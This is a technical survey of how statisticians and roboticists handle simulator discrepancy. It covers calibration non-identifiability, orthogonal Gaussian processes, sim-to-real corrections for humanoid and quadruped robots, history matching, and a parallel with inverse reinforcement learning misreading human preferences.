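When the straight line is fitted to the simple machine without a discrepancy term, the estimates of β from efforts up to 4 converge on 0.565 as the data grow. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tested whether including a discrepancy term would recover β. They added a generic Gaussian process, centred on zero, and fitted it together with the straight line.

The distribution for β became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but O'Hagan reported that it still missed 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more readings.

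The estimate may miss because a fitted line hides most of the discrepancy. Over efforts from 0 to 4, the discrepancy has a root mean square of 0.20 at the true β but 0.045 around the best-fitting line, because the fitted slope already includes much of the effect of friction. An analyst who estimates the discrepancy from the scatter around that line will set s too low. If s is 0.1 and ℓ is 2 in the calculation above, the standard deviation of β falls from 0.120 to 0.024, and the true value of 0.65 lies more than four standard deviations above the estimate.

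Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then told the Gaussian process something about friction. They imposed four conditions:

- δ(0) = 0, because the machine does no work at zero effort
- δ′(0) = 0, because friction has no effect in the limit of very low effort
- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, because losses grow with effort

The conditions at the origin determine β if the true curve is known. The slope of ζ(x) at zero is β + δ′(0), so when δ′(0) is zero, β must equal the real curve's slope of 0.65 at that point. The conditions on the sign also exclude many values of β. The discrepancy can be falling at an effort of 0.5 only if β is above 0.619, the slope of the real curve there. At 1.5, β must be above 0.562. The best-fitting value of about 0.565 meets the condition at 1.5 but not at 0.5. These conditions are useful in practice because noisy readings give only a rough estimate of the slope at the origin.

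The estimate improved with the conditions in place. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan concluded that modelers can recover the true parameter values only by using realistic priors on the discrepancy, and argued on theoretical grounds that this is typical of science-based simulators.

The improvement came from physics that was not in the readings, so if that physics is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Suppose a slipping belt also wastes 5 per cent of the work at every effort. The slope of the real curve at the origin would then be 0.6175, and the constrained method would approach that value with shrinking uncertainty, though β is still 0.65. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models* points out that the approach depends on knowing where in the input space a theory is valid, which is difficult to specify accurately in practice. Modellers of a frictionless machine know where friction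 vanishes, but few large simulators have a setting at which everyone agrees that they are exact.

### Defining the parameter as the best fit

Tuo and Wu responded to the problem by changing what θ means. They define it as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality over a chosen region of inputs:

θ* = the value of θ that minimises ∫ [ζ(x) − η(x,θ)]² dx

The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference that remains between the real curve ζ(x) and the simulator's output at θ*, the parameter value that brings the two closest. If only one value does this, θ* is identifiable, because unlimited data determine ζ(x), which in turn determines θ*. Tuo and Wu first estimate the real curve by smoothing the observations, then find the closest simulator output. Wong and colleagues use the same definition but first fit the simulator by least squares, then smooth the residuals to estimate δ(x). Xie and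 Xu's Bayesian version puts the Gaussian process on the real curve itself. Each curve drawn from the posterior has its own best-fitting θ, and the spread of those values measures the uncertainty about θ*.

Gu and Wang defend this definition on practical grounds, arguing that nobody should call a calibration successful if the same simulator predicts much better with other parameter values.

The new definition includes the chosen range of inputs. Wong and colleagues normally weight the inputs according to where the experimenter takes measurements. Under this definition, each range of effort has its own parameter, so O'Hagan's three estimates from unlimited data, 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529, are all correct.

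When a parameter stands for a physical quantity, the change of meaning can lead to a wrong estimate of that quantity. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, considers a ball falling through air and a simulator that leaves out air resistance. The ball starts at a vertical velocity of −1 metre per second, and gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared. During the first second, the simulator matches the ball's actual height, velocity and acceleration more closely with an initial velocity of −1.5 and a gravitational acceleration of 6 than with the true values.

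Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, fix the starting velocity at its true value and find that the best fit puts gravity at 7.41. They consider Tuo and Wu's definition perfect for tuning parameters but unsuitable for physical ones. In their simplest example, the simulator is θx and the real curve is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1. The best fit for θ is 2.522 instead of 3, even though the sine wave averages zero over that interval. This happens because the wave is above zero in the first half and below it in the second, where changing the slope of a straight line through the origin moves the line most.

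Li and Xiong propose to recover the physical value by fixing the average of the discrepancy in advance. For the ball, setting the average to zero over the whole second gives a gravity of 7.755. Setting it to zero over only the first half-second, when air resistance has had less effect, gives 8.941. Setting it to 0.374 over the whole second gives exactly 10. Li and Xiong call this last constraint the "oracle" constraint, because choosing it requires knowing how much higher air resistance keeps the ball on average. They acknowledge that different constraints define the parameter differently.

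### Keeping the correction away from the parameters

Plumlee accepts a definition of the Tuo and Wu kind but objects to the usual Gaussian process prior, because it contradicts the definition. At the best-fitting θ, a small change in θ cannot reduce the squared error, so the derivative of the squared error must be zero:

−2 ∫ (∂η/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

The factor ∂η/∂θ is the simulator's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with the parameter. The equation makes the discrepancy orthogonal to the gradient, which means that their product sums to zero over the inputs. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior includes many error curves that are not orthogonal to the gradient, so the discrepancy can account for some of the same differences between simulator and reality that a change in θ could.

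On the simple machine the gradient is just x. Over efforts from 0 to 4, the rule becomes

∫₀⁴ x [ζ(x) − βx] dx = 0

and therefore

β = ∫₀⁴ x ζ(x) dx / ∫₀⁴ x² dx = 12.072 / 21.333 = 0.566

This agrees to within 0.001 with O'Hagan's value of 0.565 for ordinary least squares with unlimited data. The orthogonality rule again gives the best-fitting line, because it follows from the definition of best fit.

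Plumlee builds the rule into the prior. For a simulator with one parameter, the new covariance between the errors at x and x′ is

r(x,x′) − h(x) h(x′) / H

Here r is the original covariance, h(x) is the covariance between the error at x and the sum that must be zero, and H is the variance of that sum. The subtraction removes the part of each error curve that a change in θ could reproduce. The parameter and the correction then no longer account for the same part of the readings, so the estimate of θ is less uncertain. The method assumes that the simulator's output changes smoothly with θ and that θ has a single best value, which is not at the edge of the allowed range.

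The analyst using this method must also decide what "best" means. Plumlee offers an alternative that compares the curves' slopes as well as their heights. For a simulator θx and a real curve 4x + x sin(5x), the best θ is about 3.6 if only the heights count and about 3.2 if the slopes count too. Plumlee does not distinguish physical parameters from tuning parameters, and treats every parameter as depending on nature, the simulator and the analyst's choice of loss.

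Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, find the orthogonal approach particularly appealing because it separates the roles of the parameters and the error correction in a principled way within a single Bayesian analysis. They show that parameters and errors can still be confused when modellers put the correction inside the simulator's equations, and they extend Plumlee's rule to that case. In their examples, the estimates of the parameters and the error became nearly uncorrelated.

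Gu and Wang's scaled Gaussian process assigns a probability distribution to the total squared discrepancy, Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx, and requires each discrepancy function to match a total drawn from it. Giving small totals enough probability favours values of θ at which the simulator predicts well unaided, while still letting the discrepancy correct the remaining error. On the simple machine, the total over efforts from 0 to 4 is 0.159 at the true β and 0.008 at β = 0.566. The true value needs a total about nineteen times as large, so a preference for small totals counts heavily against it.

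The conditions can be compared on the same machine with the same unlimited, exact readings at efforts from 0 to 4:

| Condition on the discrepancy | Proposed by | β it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total squared error | Tuo and Wu | 0.566 |
| Orthogonal to the gradient | Plumlee | 0.566 |
| Average of zero, efforts 0 to 4 | Li and Xiong | 0.575 |
| Average of zero, efforts 0 to 1 | Li and Xiong | 0.629 |
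| Value and slope of zero at the origin | Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan | 0.650 |

Each condition gives a unique answer, which is correct for the question being asked. Tuo and Wu ask which straight line lies closest to the curve, and the readings are enough to answer that. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan ask how efficient the machine would be without friction, and answering that also requires knowing beforehand where friction vanishes. The proof of non-identifiability still holds, because the readings alone cannot show which condition to impose.

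### Measuring more than one output

Engineers can also measure several outputs that depend on the same parameters, as Arendt and others proposed in 2012. A false value of β might fit the work that a machine does but not another output that depends on β.

The proof still holds when more outputs are measured, because any θ can match all of them if each has an unrestricted discrepancy. The extra measurements help when the simulator is right, or nearly right, about at least one output. Suppose all the work lost to friction turns into heat, which a technician measures in the same units. Work and heat then add up to 0.65x at every effort, a straight line with no discrepancy, so β is identifiable. But this again requires knowledge about the discrepancy, because the engineer has to know that it is zero for the sum.

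Nuclear TALENT's *Example* shows what can happen without such knowledge. It calibrates a simulator of collisions between heavy atomic nuclei, for which the true parameters are known. One of the quantities it estimates is the viscosity of the hot matter at each temperature. After the analysts added two measures of how the particles flow outwards, the 95 per cent intervals missed the true viscosity over most of the temperature range, even with a discrepancy term. The simulator tended to predict too much flow, and the calibration apparently compensated by raising the estimated viscosity. Adding the remaining measurements narrowed all the estimates.

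Unequal amounts of data can also make a model's fault harder to locate. *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a model with one plentiful and one sparse stream of observations, and a deliberate fault in the process behind the plentiful stream. An analysis without a discrepancy term fitted the plentiful data and produced its visible errors in the sparse stream, which would have led a modeller to look for the fault in the wrong place first.

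### Wrong conclusions about what people want

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when a program has to infer something nobody can observe directly. Jacob Steinhardt has argued that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but less useful for inferring hidden variables. Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's preferences from their actions. Some researchers hope to teach AI systems human values this way. The preferences correspond to θ, and the person's departures from the program's assumptions about human choice to δ(x).

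In the main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit of utility on the day she does the work, gains R from finishing, and loses a tiny amount for each day of delay. The program must infer R from whether she works or waits each day.

Suppose the program assumes rational choice. If R exceeds the cost, a rational Alice works on day 1, because waiting only adds penalties. If R is below the cost, she never works. The program also allows for random lapses. For example, it might expect someone who cares about the task to wait on any given day with probability 0.3, and someone who does not care with probability 0.9. Six days of waiting are then 3⁶, or 729, times as probable for someone who does not care.

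Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version, in which the program also inferred how random Alice's choices were. After Alice had waited six days, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. She then did the work on the last possible day. The estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now attributed her whole sequence of actions to very random choices.

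The program had left out procrastination. Psychologists often describe it as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by, for instance, 1 + d. Suppose that R is 4, four times the cost of the work, and that the reward arrives two days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33, to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the ninth, the last day she can work, and works then because 0.33 is better than nothing.

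A second program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that Alice did not care. As with the simple machine, the estimate was confident and wrong when the model had no term for the missing structure. Including that structure made the program less certain, which was appropriate because nine days of behaviour are compatible with several explanations.

High predictive accuracy does little to rule out a wrong model. A program that assumed Alice did not care, and would therefore wait every day, would have been right on eight days out of nine. Steinhardt and Evans give a more extreme case, in which someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that infers the person enjoys boring work will predict 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A program that models the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its model could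 bring it below 99 per cent.

A stricter score, which rewards well-judged probabilities, does not necessarily help. If the first program gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, and so gives the events of day 100 only 0.01, the product of its probabilities over the hundred days is about 0.0037. A program with the right explanation scores lower if it gives each day's true action a probability below about 0.946. Its slight doubt about ordinary days lowers its score more than a badly wrong prediction on the day that matters lowers the first program's.

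Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that more detailed observation would expose the false explanation, since someone studying for an exam, for example, might choose different pages from someone reading for pleasure. They accept the point, but note that researchers once expected language models based on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that mostly ignored grammar, and the simpler models did better. Neural networks have since overtaken both kinds, so the comparison is dated, but it does show that a model closer to the real mechanism can predict less well.

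Their other cases involve false beliefs and missing information. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password appears to enjoy resetting it. In each case, the program records the person's actions correctly but infers the wrong reason for them.

### If the weights mean nothing

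A sceptic could reply that none of this matters for a neural network, whose weights are all tuning parameters. Even Li and Xiong recommend choosing those by best fit. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so not knowing which set of weights is "true" does no harm.

The sceptic is right about the weights, but the network's users may also care about hidden quantities in the world, which do have true values, and some decisions depend on them. At an effort of 6, for example, the simple machine does 3.0 units of work, and an engineer with enough readings there will predict this correctly whatever β is. If a supplier offers frictionless bearings, the machine would do 3.9 units with them, a gain of 0.9, because the true β is 0.65. An engineer who takes the best-fitting value of 0.566 for the frictionless efficiency expects 3.4,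 a gain of only 0.4. If the bearings cost as much as 0.6 units of work are worth, an engineer who knows the true β buys them and one who uses 0.566 does not, though both correctly predict the present machine's work at that effort.

Knowing the sum is enough for any decision that leaves the machine as it is. New bearings would remove the discrepancy but leave β unchanged, so their value depends on how much of the sum is discrepancy. The same problem arises for an AI system that assists Alice. Two explanations of her first six days may both predict that she will wait on day 7. If she does not care about the paper, the system should stop reminding her, but if she is procrastinating, an earlier deadline would help. A system that picks the wrong explanation will respond in the wrong way, and its accurate predictions will not reveal the error. A similar ambiguity arises when people ask whether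 an AI system broke a rule because of a mistaken belief or a motive.

The proof covers only data of the given kind, so a different kind of data could still separate wrong parameters from a wrong model. An engineer can fit frictionless bearings to one machine and measure what it does. A program can ask Alice whether she would like an earlier deadline, which might appeal to a procrastinator but would be pointless to someone who did not care. Steinhardt and Evans make the related suggestion of identifying the predictions most closely tied to a person's preferences and concentrating on getting those right. To choose such a test, however, someone must already suspect what the model has left out. A program whose model includes only rational choice and random lapses has no reason to offer Alice an earlier deadline.

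## The view that the correction belongs inside the simulator

An engineer who finds that the simple machine does less work than predicted can lower the prediction or add friction to the model. Many engineers and roboticists would add the friction, because they prefer to correct an error where it arises. Their simulators usually work in small steps. Each step takes the system's present state, such as positions and speeds, and calculates the state a moment later. An error in one step carries over into all the later ones, so the error in the final output depends on the whole sequence of steps.

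Suppose a simulator of a falling ball leaves out air resistance. Every tenth of a second it adds 1 metre per second to the ball's speed, while the real ball gains only 1 − 0.05v, where v is its current speed. After one second the simulated speed is too high by 1.97 metres per second if the ball started from rest, and by 5.99 if someone threw it downwards at 10. A correction to the final speed therefore has to change with the starting speed and the duration of the fall, while adding −0.05v at each step works for every fall.

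Roboticists also want the correction inside the simulator because they train policies there. A walking robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025). On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation. The policy reacts to each simulated state in turn, so if the correction came only at the end of a run, the policy would already have adapted to the wrong physics.

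### Learning the error of a single step

Some of the early work on this idea came from statisticians. Kennedy and O'Hagan designed their method for separate experiments at different inputs. When a simulator produces a long time series, their discrepancy becomes a function from the starting conditions to the whole series, and estimating it takes many independent series. Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues, in *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators*, put the discrepancy into the step instead:

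x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + δ(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, f is the simulator's calculation of one step, and u(t) stands for outside influences such as the weather. Each step is now an example, so a single long series supplies many of them.

They tried this on a simulator that turns rainfall into river flow for the Abercrombie catchment in New South Wales, Australia. The simulator tracks the depth of water in the soil, in the ground and in the river. For each of these, the discrepancy was a weighted sum of the three depths, the rainfall and the potential evaporation, plus a random term. Only the river flow had been measured, so nobody could calculate the errors for soil and groundwater directly. Instead, the fitting algorithm generated plausible histories of all three depths that agreed with the measured flow, fitted the weights to those histories, and repeated both steps.

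On the 180 days of 1975 used for fitting, the learned discrepancy cut the mean square error of next-day forecasts from 0.276 to 0.099. A simpler version, which treated the error in each step as purely random, cut it to 0.155. Wilkinson and colleagues then forecast the same months of 1976, scoring the results on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than quoting the usual range of flows. The simulator alone scored 60, the version with random error 81, and the learned discrepancy 21. The regression had probably over-fitted to the one large storm in the 1975 data. The discrepancy also seemed to take different forms in summer and winter.

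The simulator's own parameters stayed fixed. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that fitting the parameters and the discrepancy together would usually make them hard to tell apart, in which case moving the correction inside the simulator does not remove the identifiability problem.

### Where a correction can go in a robot simulator

Bao and colleagues trace the sim-to-real gap in walking robots to errors in the robot's dynamics, the contact between foot and ground, the robot's estimates of its own state, and the numerical solution of the equations. Motors are often a cause, because simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque, or turning force, whereas a real one responds late and has limits on its voltage, current and temperature.

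In a typical legged robot, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second. A simple controller turns each joint's distance from its target into a torque, which moves the robot. Engineers can add a learned correction at different points in this chain. The robot's state at time t is s(t), and the policy's action is a(t).

A next-state correction changes the result of the step:

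s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + δ(s(t), a(t))

A corrective action changes what goes into the step:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t) + Δ(s(t), a(t)))

A component correction changes one part of the simulator. For a motor, it can be an extra torque:

τ(t) = K₁(a(t) − q(t)) − K₂v(t) + Δτ(s(t))

where τ is the torque, q the joint's angle, v its speed, and K₁ and K₂ are fixed settings of the controller.

The next-state correction is the most flexible, since it can represent any error that depends on the state and the action. However, it can produce impossible states, such as a foot below the floor. A corrective action passes through the simulator's physics, so the resulting motion obeys that physics, but it cannot reproduce an effect that no command would cause, such as the push of a gust of wind against the torso. A motor correction can represent even fewer errors, but if the motors are at fault, it should apply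 to any movement that uses them.

### ASAP, step by step

The best-known recent example of a corrective action comes from Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, who wanted a humanoid robot to copy athletic movements. Their robot was the Unitree G1, which is 1.35 metres tall, and they controlled 23 of its joints. The method has six steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation. The researchers filmed people jumping, kicking and balancing, converted the films into movements that the robot's body could make, and used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train policies that follow them.
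2. Run the policies on the real robot and record what happens. A motion-capture system and the robot's own sensors log its position, speed, orientation and joint angles, together with every action.
3. Replay the recording in simulation. The simulator starts from a recorded state and receives the recorded actions. Its robot soon departs from the real one's path.
4. Learn the corrective action. A second neural network receives the state and the action and outputs a change to the action. Its reward is higher when the next simulated state matches the recorded one, with a penalty for large changes.
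5. Freeze that network, build it into the simulator, and continue training the original policies there.
6. Put the retrained policies on the real robot, without the corrective network.

The network has to be removed before the policy runs on real hardware, because its purpose is to reproduce the hardware's shortcomings in the simulator. Suppose that a real motor delivers only 80 per cent of the movement commanded, while the simulated one delivers all of it. The network learns to shrink each command by a fifth. A policy retrained with the network in place learns to command 1.25 times the movement it needs, and the real motor then delivers the right amount. If the network were still attached, the command would shrink twice and the joint would make only 80 per cent of the movement needed.

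Gao and colleagues ran most of their comparisons between simulators, training in IsaacGym and using IsaacSim and Genesis as stand-ins for reality. The alternatives were making no correction, adjusting physical parameters such as masses and controller settings, and learning a next-state correction. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body, in millimetres, first for one second of replay and then for retrained policies attempting the hardest movements.

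| Method | Replay, IsaacSim | Replay, Genesis | Hard movements, IsaacSim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 | 82.5 | 148 | 175 |
| Adjusted parameters | 77.6 | 76.5 | 165 | 186 |
| Next-state correction | 68.1 | 50.2 | 137 | 190 |
| Corrective action | 37.9 | 36.9 | 129 | 129 |

In replay, the corrective action helped only over longer periods. Over a quarter of a second in IsaacSim, its error was 19.9 millimetres, against 19.5 without correction. After a second, the next-state correction matched the robot's posture slightly better than the corrective action did, but small errors in each step accumulated and the robot's body as a whole drifted further. Policies trained with the next-state correction completed only two thirds of the hard movements in IsaacSim, while those trained with the corrective action completed all of them.

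Performance also improved less than replay accuracy did. The corrective action more than halved the replay error in both simulators, but the error on hard movements fell by only 13 per cent in IsaacSim and 26 per cent in Genesis. A policy that receives joint measurements already compensates for some of the simulator's errors. During replay the commands are fixed, so this compensation is absent.

To test whether retraining helped only by making the policies more tolerant of disturbance, the researchers retrained other policies with random noise added to their actions. A moderate amount of noise reduced the error in Genesis, but by less than the learned correction did. They also tried calculating, without retraining, which command would cancel the correction at each moment. This did worse than retraining because it matched only one step at a time and ignored later consequences.

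On the real robot, correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, and the athletic movements overheated the motors and broke two robots. The researchers therefore used 100 clips to correct only the four ankle joints, where the G1's linkage is difficult to simulate. They compared the result only with the uncorrected policy. The position error fell by 18 per cent, from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres, on a kick that was among the recorded movements, and by 30 per cent, from 159 to 112 millimetres, on a balancing movement that was not. ASAP thus improved performance on the real robot, but its advantage over parameter adjustment and next-state corrections was shown only in tests between simulators.

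### Correcting the motors alone

ASAP's need for motion capture and many clips led other roboticists to look for a narrower correction. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the G1 and, like ASAP, adds a learned amount to each joint's target angle. But the network for a joint receives only that joint's speed and its distance from the target over the last 60 milliseconds, and joints with the same type of motor share a network. The network can therefore learn how a type of motor responds, but not that a particular kick goes wrong.

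Such a network can still learn the wrong correction if the replay starts from a slightly wrong pose. Many simulators produce the ground's force by letting the foot sink very slightly into the floor. In the simulator used here, raising the robot by 2 millimetres halves the upward force on it, and tilting the foot by 2 degrees changes the turning force by about 45 per cent. A replay that starts with the foot slightly too high therefore begins with the wrong forces, and the network learns to treat the difference as a motor error, which is another form of the confusion between parameters and discrepancy.

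Fey and colleagues dealt with this problem by training separate networks in simulation to estimate, from the robot's joint and balance sensors, how the simulated foot should rest on the floor to produce the same forces. In tests between simulators, policies kept the robot upright for 20 seconds in 96.7 per cent of trials when these networks had set the starting position for the replays, and in 49.8 per cent when a cruder estimate had set it.

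The researchers used 6.5 minutes of real data from ordinary walking, recorded without motion capture. When they replayed a recording of the robot running that was not in the network's training data, the correction reduced the mismatch in total torque by 69 per cent. They then trained policies in the corrected simulator and compared them on the real robot with policies trained in the uncorrected simulator with some random variation in the robot's properties. The new running policy kept the same speeds with 20 per cent less torque. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the old policy triggered the motors' overheating protection within seconds, while the new one kept going. Training in the corrected simulator also reduced the force error by 43 per cent when the robot pulled on a force gauge through an exercise band. After further training to jump higher, the old policy failed on landing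 and the new one landed stably.

These gains in real performance came on tasks quite unlike the walking that supplied the data, which supports the idea that a correction carries over to new tasks when it is made in the faulty part of the simulator. The exact form of the correction seemed to matter less. In a simulated comparison, correcting the target angle, adding a torque, and replacing the motor model with one trained on torque readings gave similar results. Fey and colleagues note that their network does not capture effects involving several motors at once, or changes in a motor's behaviour as it heats up.

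### Matching distributions instead of moments

Both methods compare simulation and reality moment by moment, which requires restarting the simulator from matching states. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) drops that requirement. Its method collects all the joint angles, joint speeds and actions from a set of real runs and from simulated runs with the same commands, then compares the two collections without regard to time.

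The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between simulation and reality for one quantity at a time. Suppose a knee's angle takes the values 30, 10 and 20 degrees in simulation and 12, 36 and 21 degrees in reality. Sorting each list gives 10, 20, 30 and 12, 21, 36, and the gaps between the sorted values are 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. A search algorithm then adjusts the correction to make such distances small across all joints.

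The method can fit any kind of correction, so Dao and Fern could compare several on the same robot, the four-legged Unitree Go2. In one test between simulators, the target differed from the original only in six values for the joints' friction and inertia. Adjusting those six parameters worked almost as well as training in the target, while neural-network corrections to the actions or torques brought no benefit. In another test, the target robot had a spring on one rear leg. No friction or inertia values can reproduce the effect of a spring, and policies trained with adjusted parameters performed far worse than the original policy, while both kinds of neural network helped. Parameters are easier to fit when the simulator's equations have the right form, so a more flexible correction is worth the extra difficulty only when the form is wrong.

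For the real spring test, the researchers tied a spring to the robot's leg and recorded 64 four-second runs, a little over four minutes of data, using only the robot's own sensors. They fitted a torque correction for the affected joint and retrained the policy. In a four-second forward walk at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the original policy finished with an error of 2 metres along its path, compared with 0.18 metres for the retrained policy. The retrained policy also succeeded in one sideways direction where the original had failed altogether.

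They repeated the procedure with an unmodified Go2 walking on its hind legs. The forward drift during one sideways walk fell from 1.2 to 0.2 metres. Performance got worse on some commands, and in one turn the robot's displacement rose from about 0.03 to 0.3 metres, though these measurements are rough because they were taken by hand and the robot cannot stand still. As with ASAP, the only comparison on hardware was with the original policy.

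An attempt to use the method on a humanoid robot called Digit failed. Digit's policy could not make it walk backwards without falling, so the recordings contained no backward walking for the simulator to match. Including the falls would not have helped, because a robot can fall in many ways, and the search can match a set of falls by giving the simulated robot any defect that knocks it over. The method needs a policy that already works well enough to produce informative data.

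### Corrections that use the simulator's intermediate results

A statistical method from 2026 keeps the correction at the output but takes its inputs from inside the simulator. On the way to its answer, a large simulator calculates many intermediate quantities, which analysts usually ignore when they calibrate it. Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, write the observation as

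y = f(x,θ) + δ(ν(x,θ), φ) + ε

where ν stands for the chosen intermediate quantities and φ for the discrepancy's own parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy depends only on the inputs x.

Suppose the simple machine's simulator also calculated the load on the bearings. Friction depends on this load, which depends in turn on the effort and the machine's design. If the discrepancy were learned as a function of load instead of effort, it might fit other machines with the same bearings as well as this one.

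To choose the intermediate quantities, Yuchi and colleagues try each one alone, keep those that clearly reduce the error, and then try combinations of them. They fit the parameters and the discrepancy together, and use Gu and Wang's scaled Gaussian process to keep the discrepancy small. The intermediate quantities change with θ, which gives the parameters and the discrepancy more ways to interact. The paper applies the method to the binding energies of atomic nuclei, where the simulator is misspecified because it solves an approximate equation. The method predicted measured energies better than the baselines did. Because the data are laboratory measurements, the study tests only prediction and has no policy to improve.

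### When the simulator is itself a neural network

A learned world model also works in steps, so engineers can correct it in the same places. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats its state as latent, which means the state is a list of numbers that the network has learned to use to summarize what has happened so far. The ReDRAW method adds a residual, or learned correction, to such a model.

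Checking a correction to a network's latent state is harder than checking one in a physical simulator. An engineer can see when a correction puts a simulated foot below the floor, but a latent number has no agreed physical meaning and so no obvious limits. The network also has no motor model to correct separately, unless its designers built one in. A language model's expectations are implicit, so there may be no step to correct.

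A comparison in the Contact-UAN work suggests that correcting a physical simulator takes far less data than learning a whole world model. In a test between simulators, a policy trained with a motor correction and five minutes of data stayed up as long as one trained directly in the target simulator. A fully learned world model received about 33 hours of data, and the best policy trained in it lasted 38 per cent as long, against 33 per cent for a policy with no correction. Fey and colleagues call this their best effort at adapting someone else's method, so a specialist might get more out of the learned model. Still, the corrected simulator already included gravity, rigid bodies and contact, so the network had to learn only the rest.

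### Events that give no warning

All the robot corrections above calculate the adjustment from what the robot has sensed or done up to that moment. In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) object that this information is sometimes insufficient. Suppose a robot cannot see the ground, and its foot meets a hidden block on half of its steps. The foot stops at once if there is a block and travels another 10 centimetres if there is none. Until contact, the sensor readings are the same in both cases. A network trained to minimise its squared error will predict 5 centimetres, a distance the foot never travels.

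Their alternative uses the simulator's internal state, which includes the position of every block. An encoder network processes a simulated step after it has happened and summarises whatever the earlier observations did not determine, such as a sudden contact. A translator network converts this summary into the form it would take in reality, and a decoder turns the result into a predicted real outcome, which replaces the simulator's outcome. Nobody can arrange for a real and a simulated foot to hit the same block in the same way, so the translator trains on unmatched examples. One of its main constraints is that translating a summary to the real form and back should return the original.

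Yao and colleagues tested the predictions between simulators, on tasks with strong hidden influences. When a 5-kilogram ball rolled in a box on a four-legged robot's back, the one-step mean square error was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a recurrent network that remembers past observations. For a robot arm under unseen forces, the errors were 0.401 and 0.515, respectively. A next-state correction based on past observations brought little improvement on these tasks. The comparison did not include a corrective action or a motor correction.

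The objection holds where a correction depends on something that earlier readings give no sign of, but it applies to some methods less than others. A motor correction adjusts only how the motor responds to its command, and the simulator still calculates the contact, including contact with the block. The joint's recent behaviour may be enough to make that adjustment. The Contact-UAN tests offer some support for this, because the survival rate was almost the same whether replays started from an estimate based on recent sensor readings (96.7 per cent) or from the true contact state (between 96.6 and 98.4 per cent). However, those estimates assumed flat ground, where a foot rarely meets anything unexpected.

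Past information was useful even on the arm. The present observation and action accounted for 66 to 73 per cent of the variation in the hidden force, and adding the outcome of the step raised this only to between 73 and 78 per cent. World Translation also depends on the simulator containing the relevant effect in some form, so it cannot translate the effect of a ball that the simulated robot does not carry.

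The researchers recorded 20 minutes of movement on a real Go2 with the ball in its box and retrained a policy with the translated outcomes. The error in following turning commands fell from 0.25 to 0.18 radians per second, with about the same stability and slightly higher power use. A policy trained with randomized simulator parameters did worse than the original, at 0.33. The real test included no residual method, so it does not show that translation beats a corrective action on hardware. Overwriting the simulator's state can also make it inconsistent, because hidden parts of the simulator keep their old values. Yao and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the translated outcome as the target and a corrective action to reach it.

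## The view that decisions should allow for the error rather than remove it

Every correction so far, whether to the simulator's output or its internal steps, requires learning what the simulator gets wrong. On the fourth view, people can often manage without that knowledge by leaving the simulator as it is and drawing more cautious conclusions from it. For example, they might keep parameter values that fit imperfectly, or choose an action that would still be acceptable if the simulator were somewhat wrong. To do this, they need a rough idea of how large the error could be, which is usually easier to get than its shape.

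### Discarding only what clearly does not fit

Statisticians who use history matching do not look for the best parameter value. They discard the values whose misfit is too large for the known sources of error to explain, and keep the rest. Goldstein and colleagues measure the misfit with a quantity called implausibility:

I(θ) = |η(x,θ) − z| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

Here V₁ is the emulator's variance, V₂ the variance allowed for discrepancy and V₃ the variance of the measurement noise. If the simulator is fast enough to run directly, V₁ is zero. They discard θ when its implausibility exceeds 3, because any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 per cent of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. When there are several observations, they use the largest implausibility, so one bad misfit rules a value out.

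On the simple machine, take a single reading of 2.167 at an effort of 4, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The simulator predicts 4β. With no allowance for discrepancy, 4β must lie within 0.15 of the reading, so β must be between 0.504 and 0.579. That range excludes the true value of 0.65. Allowing for discrepancy widens it:

| Standard deviation allowed for discrepancy | Values of β kept | Is 0.65 kept? |
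|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.504 to 0.579 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.458 to 0.626 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.387 to 0.696 | yes |
| 1 | everything up to 1.293 | yes |

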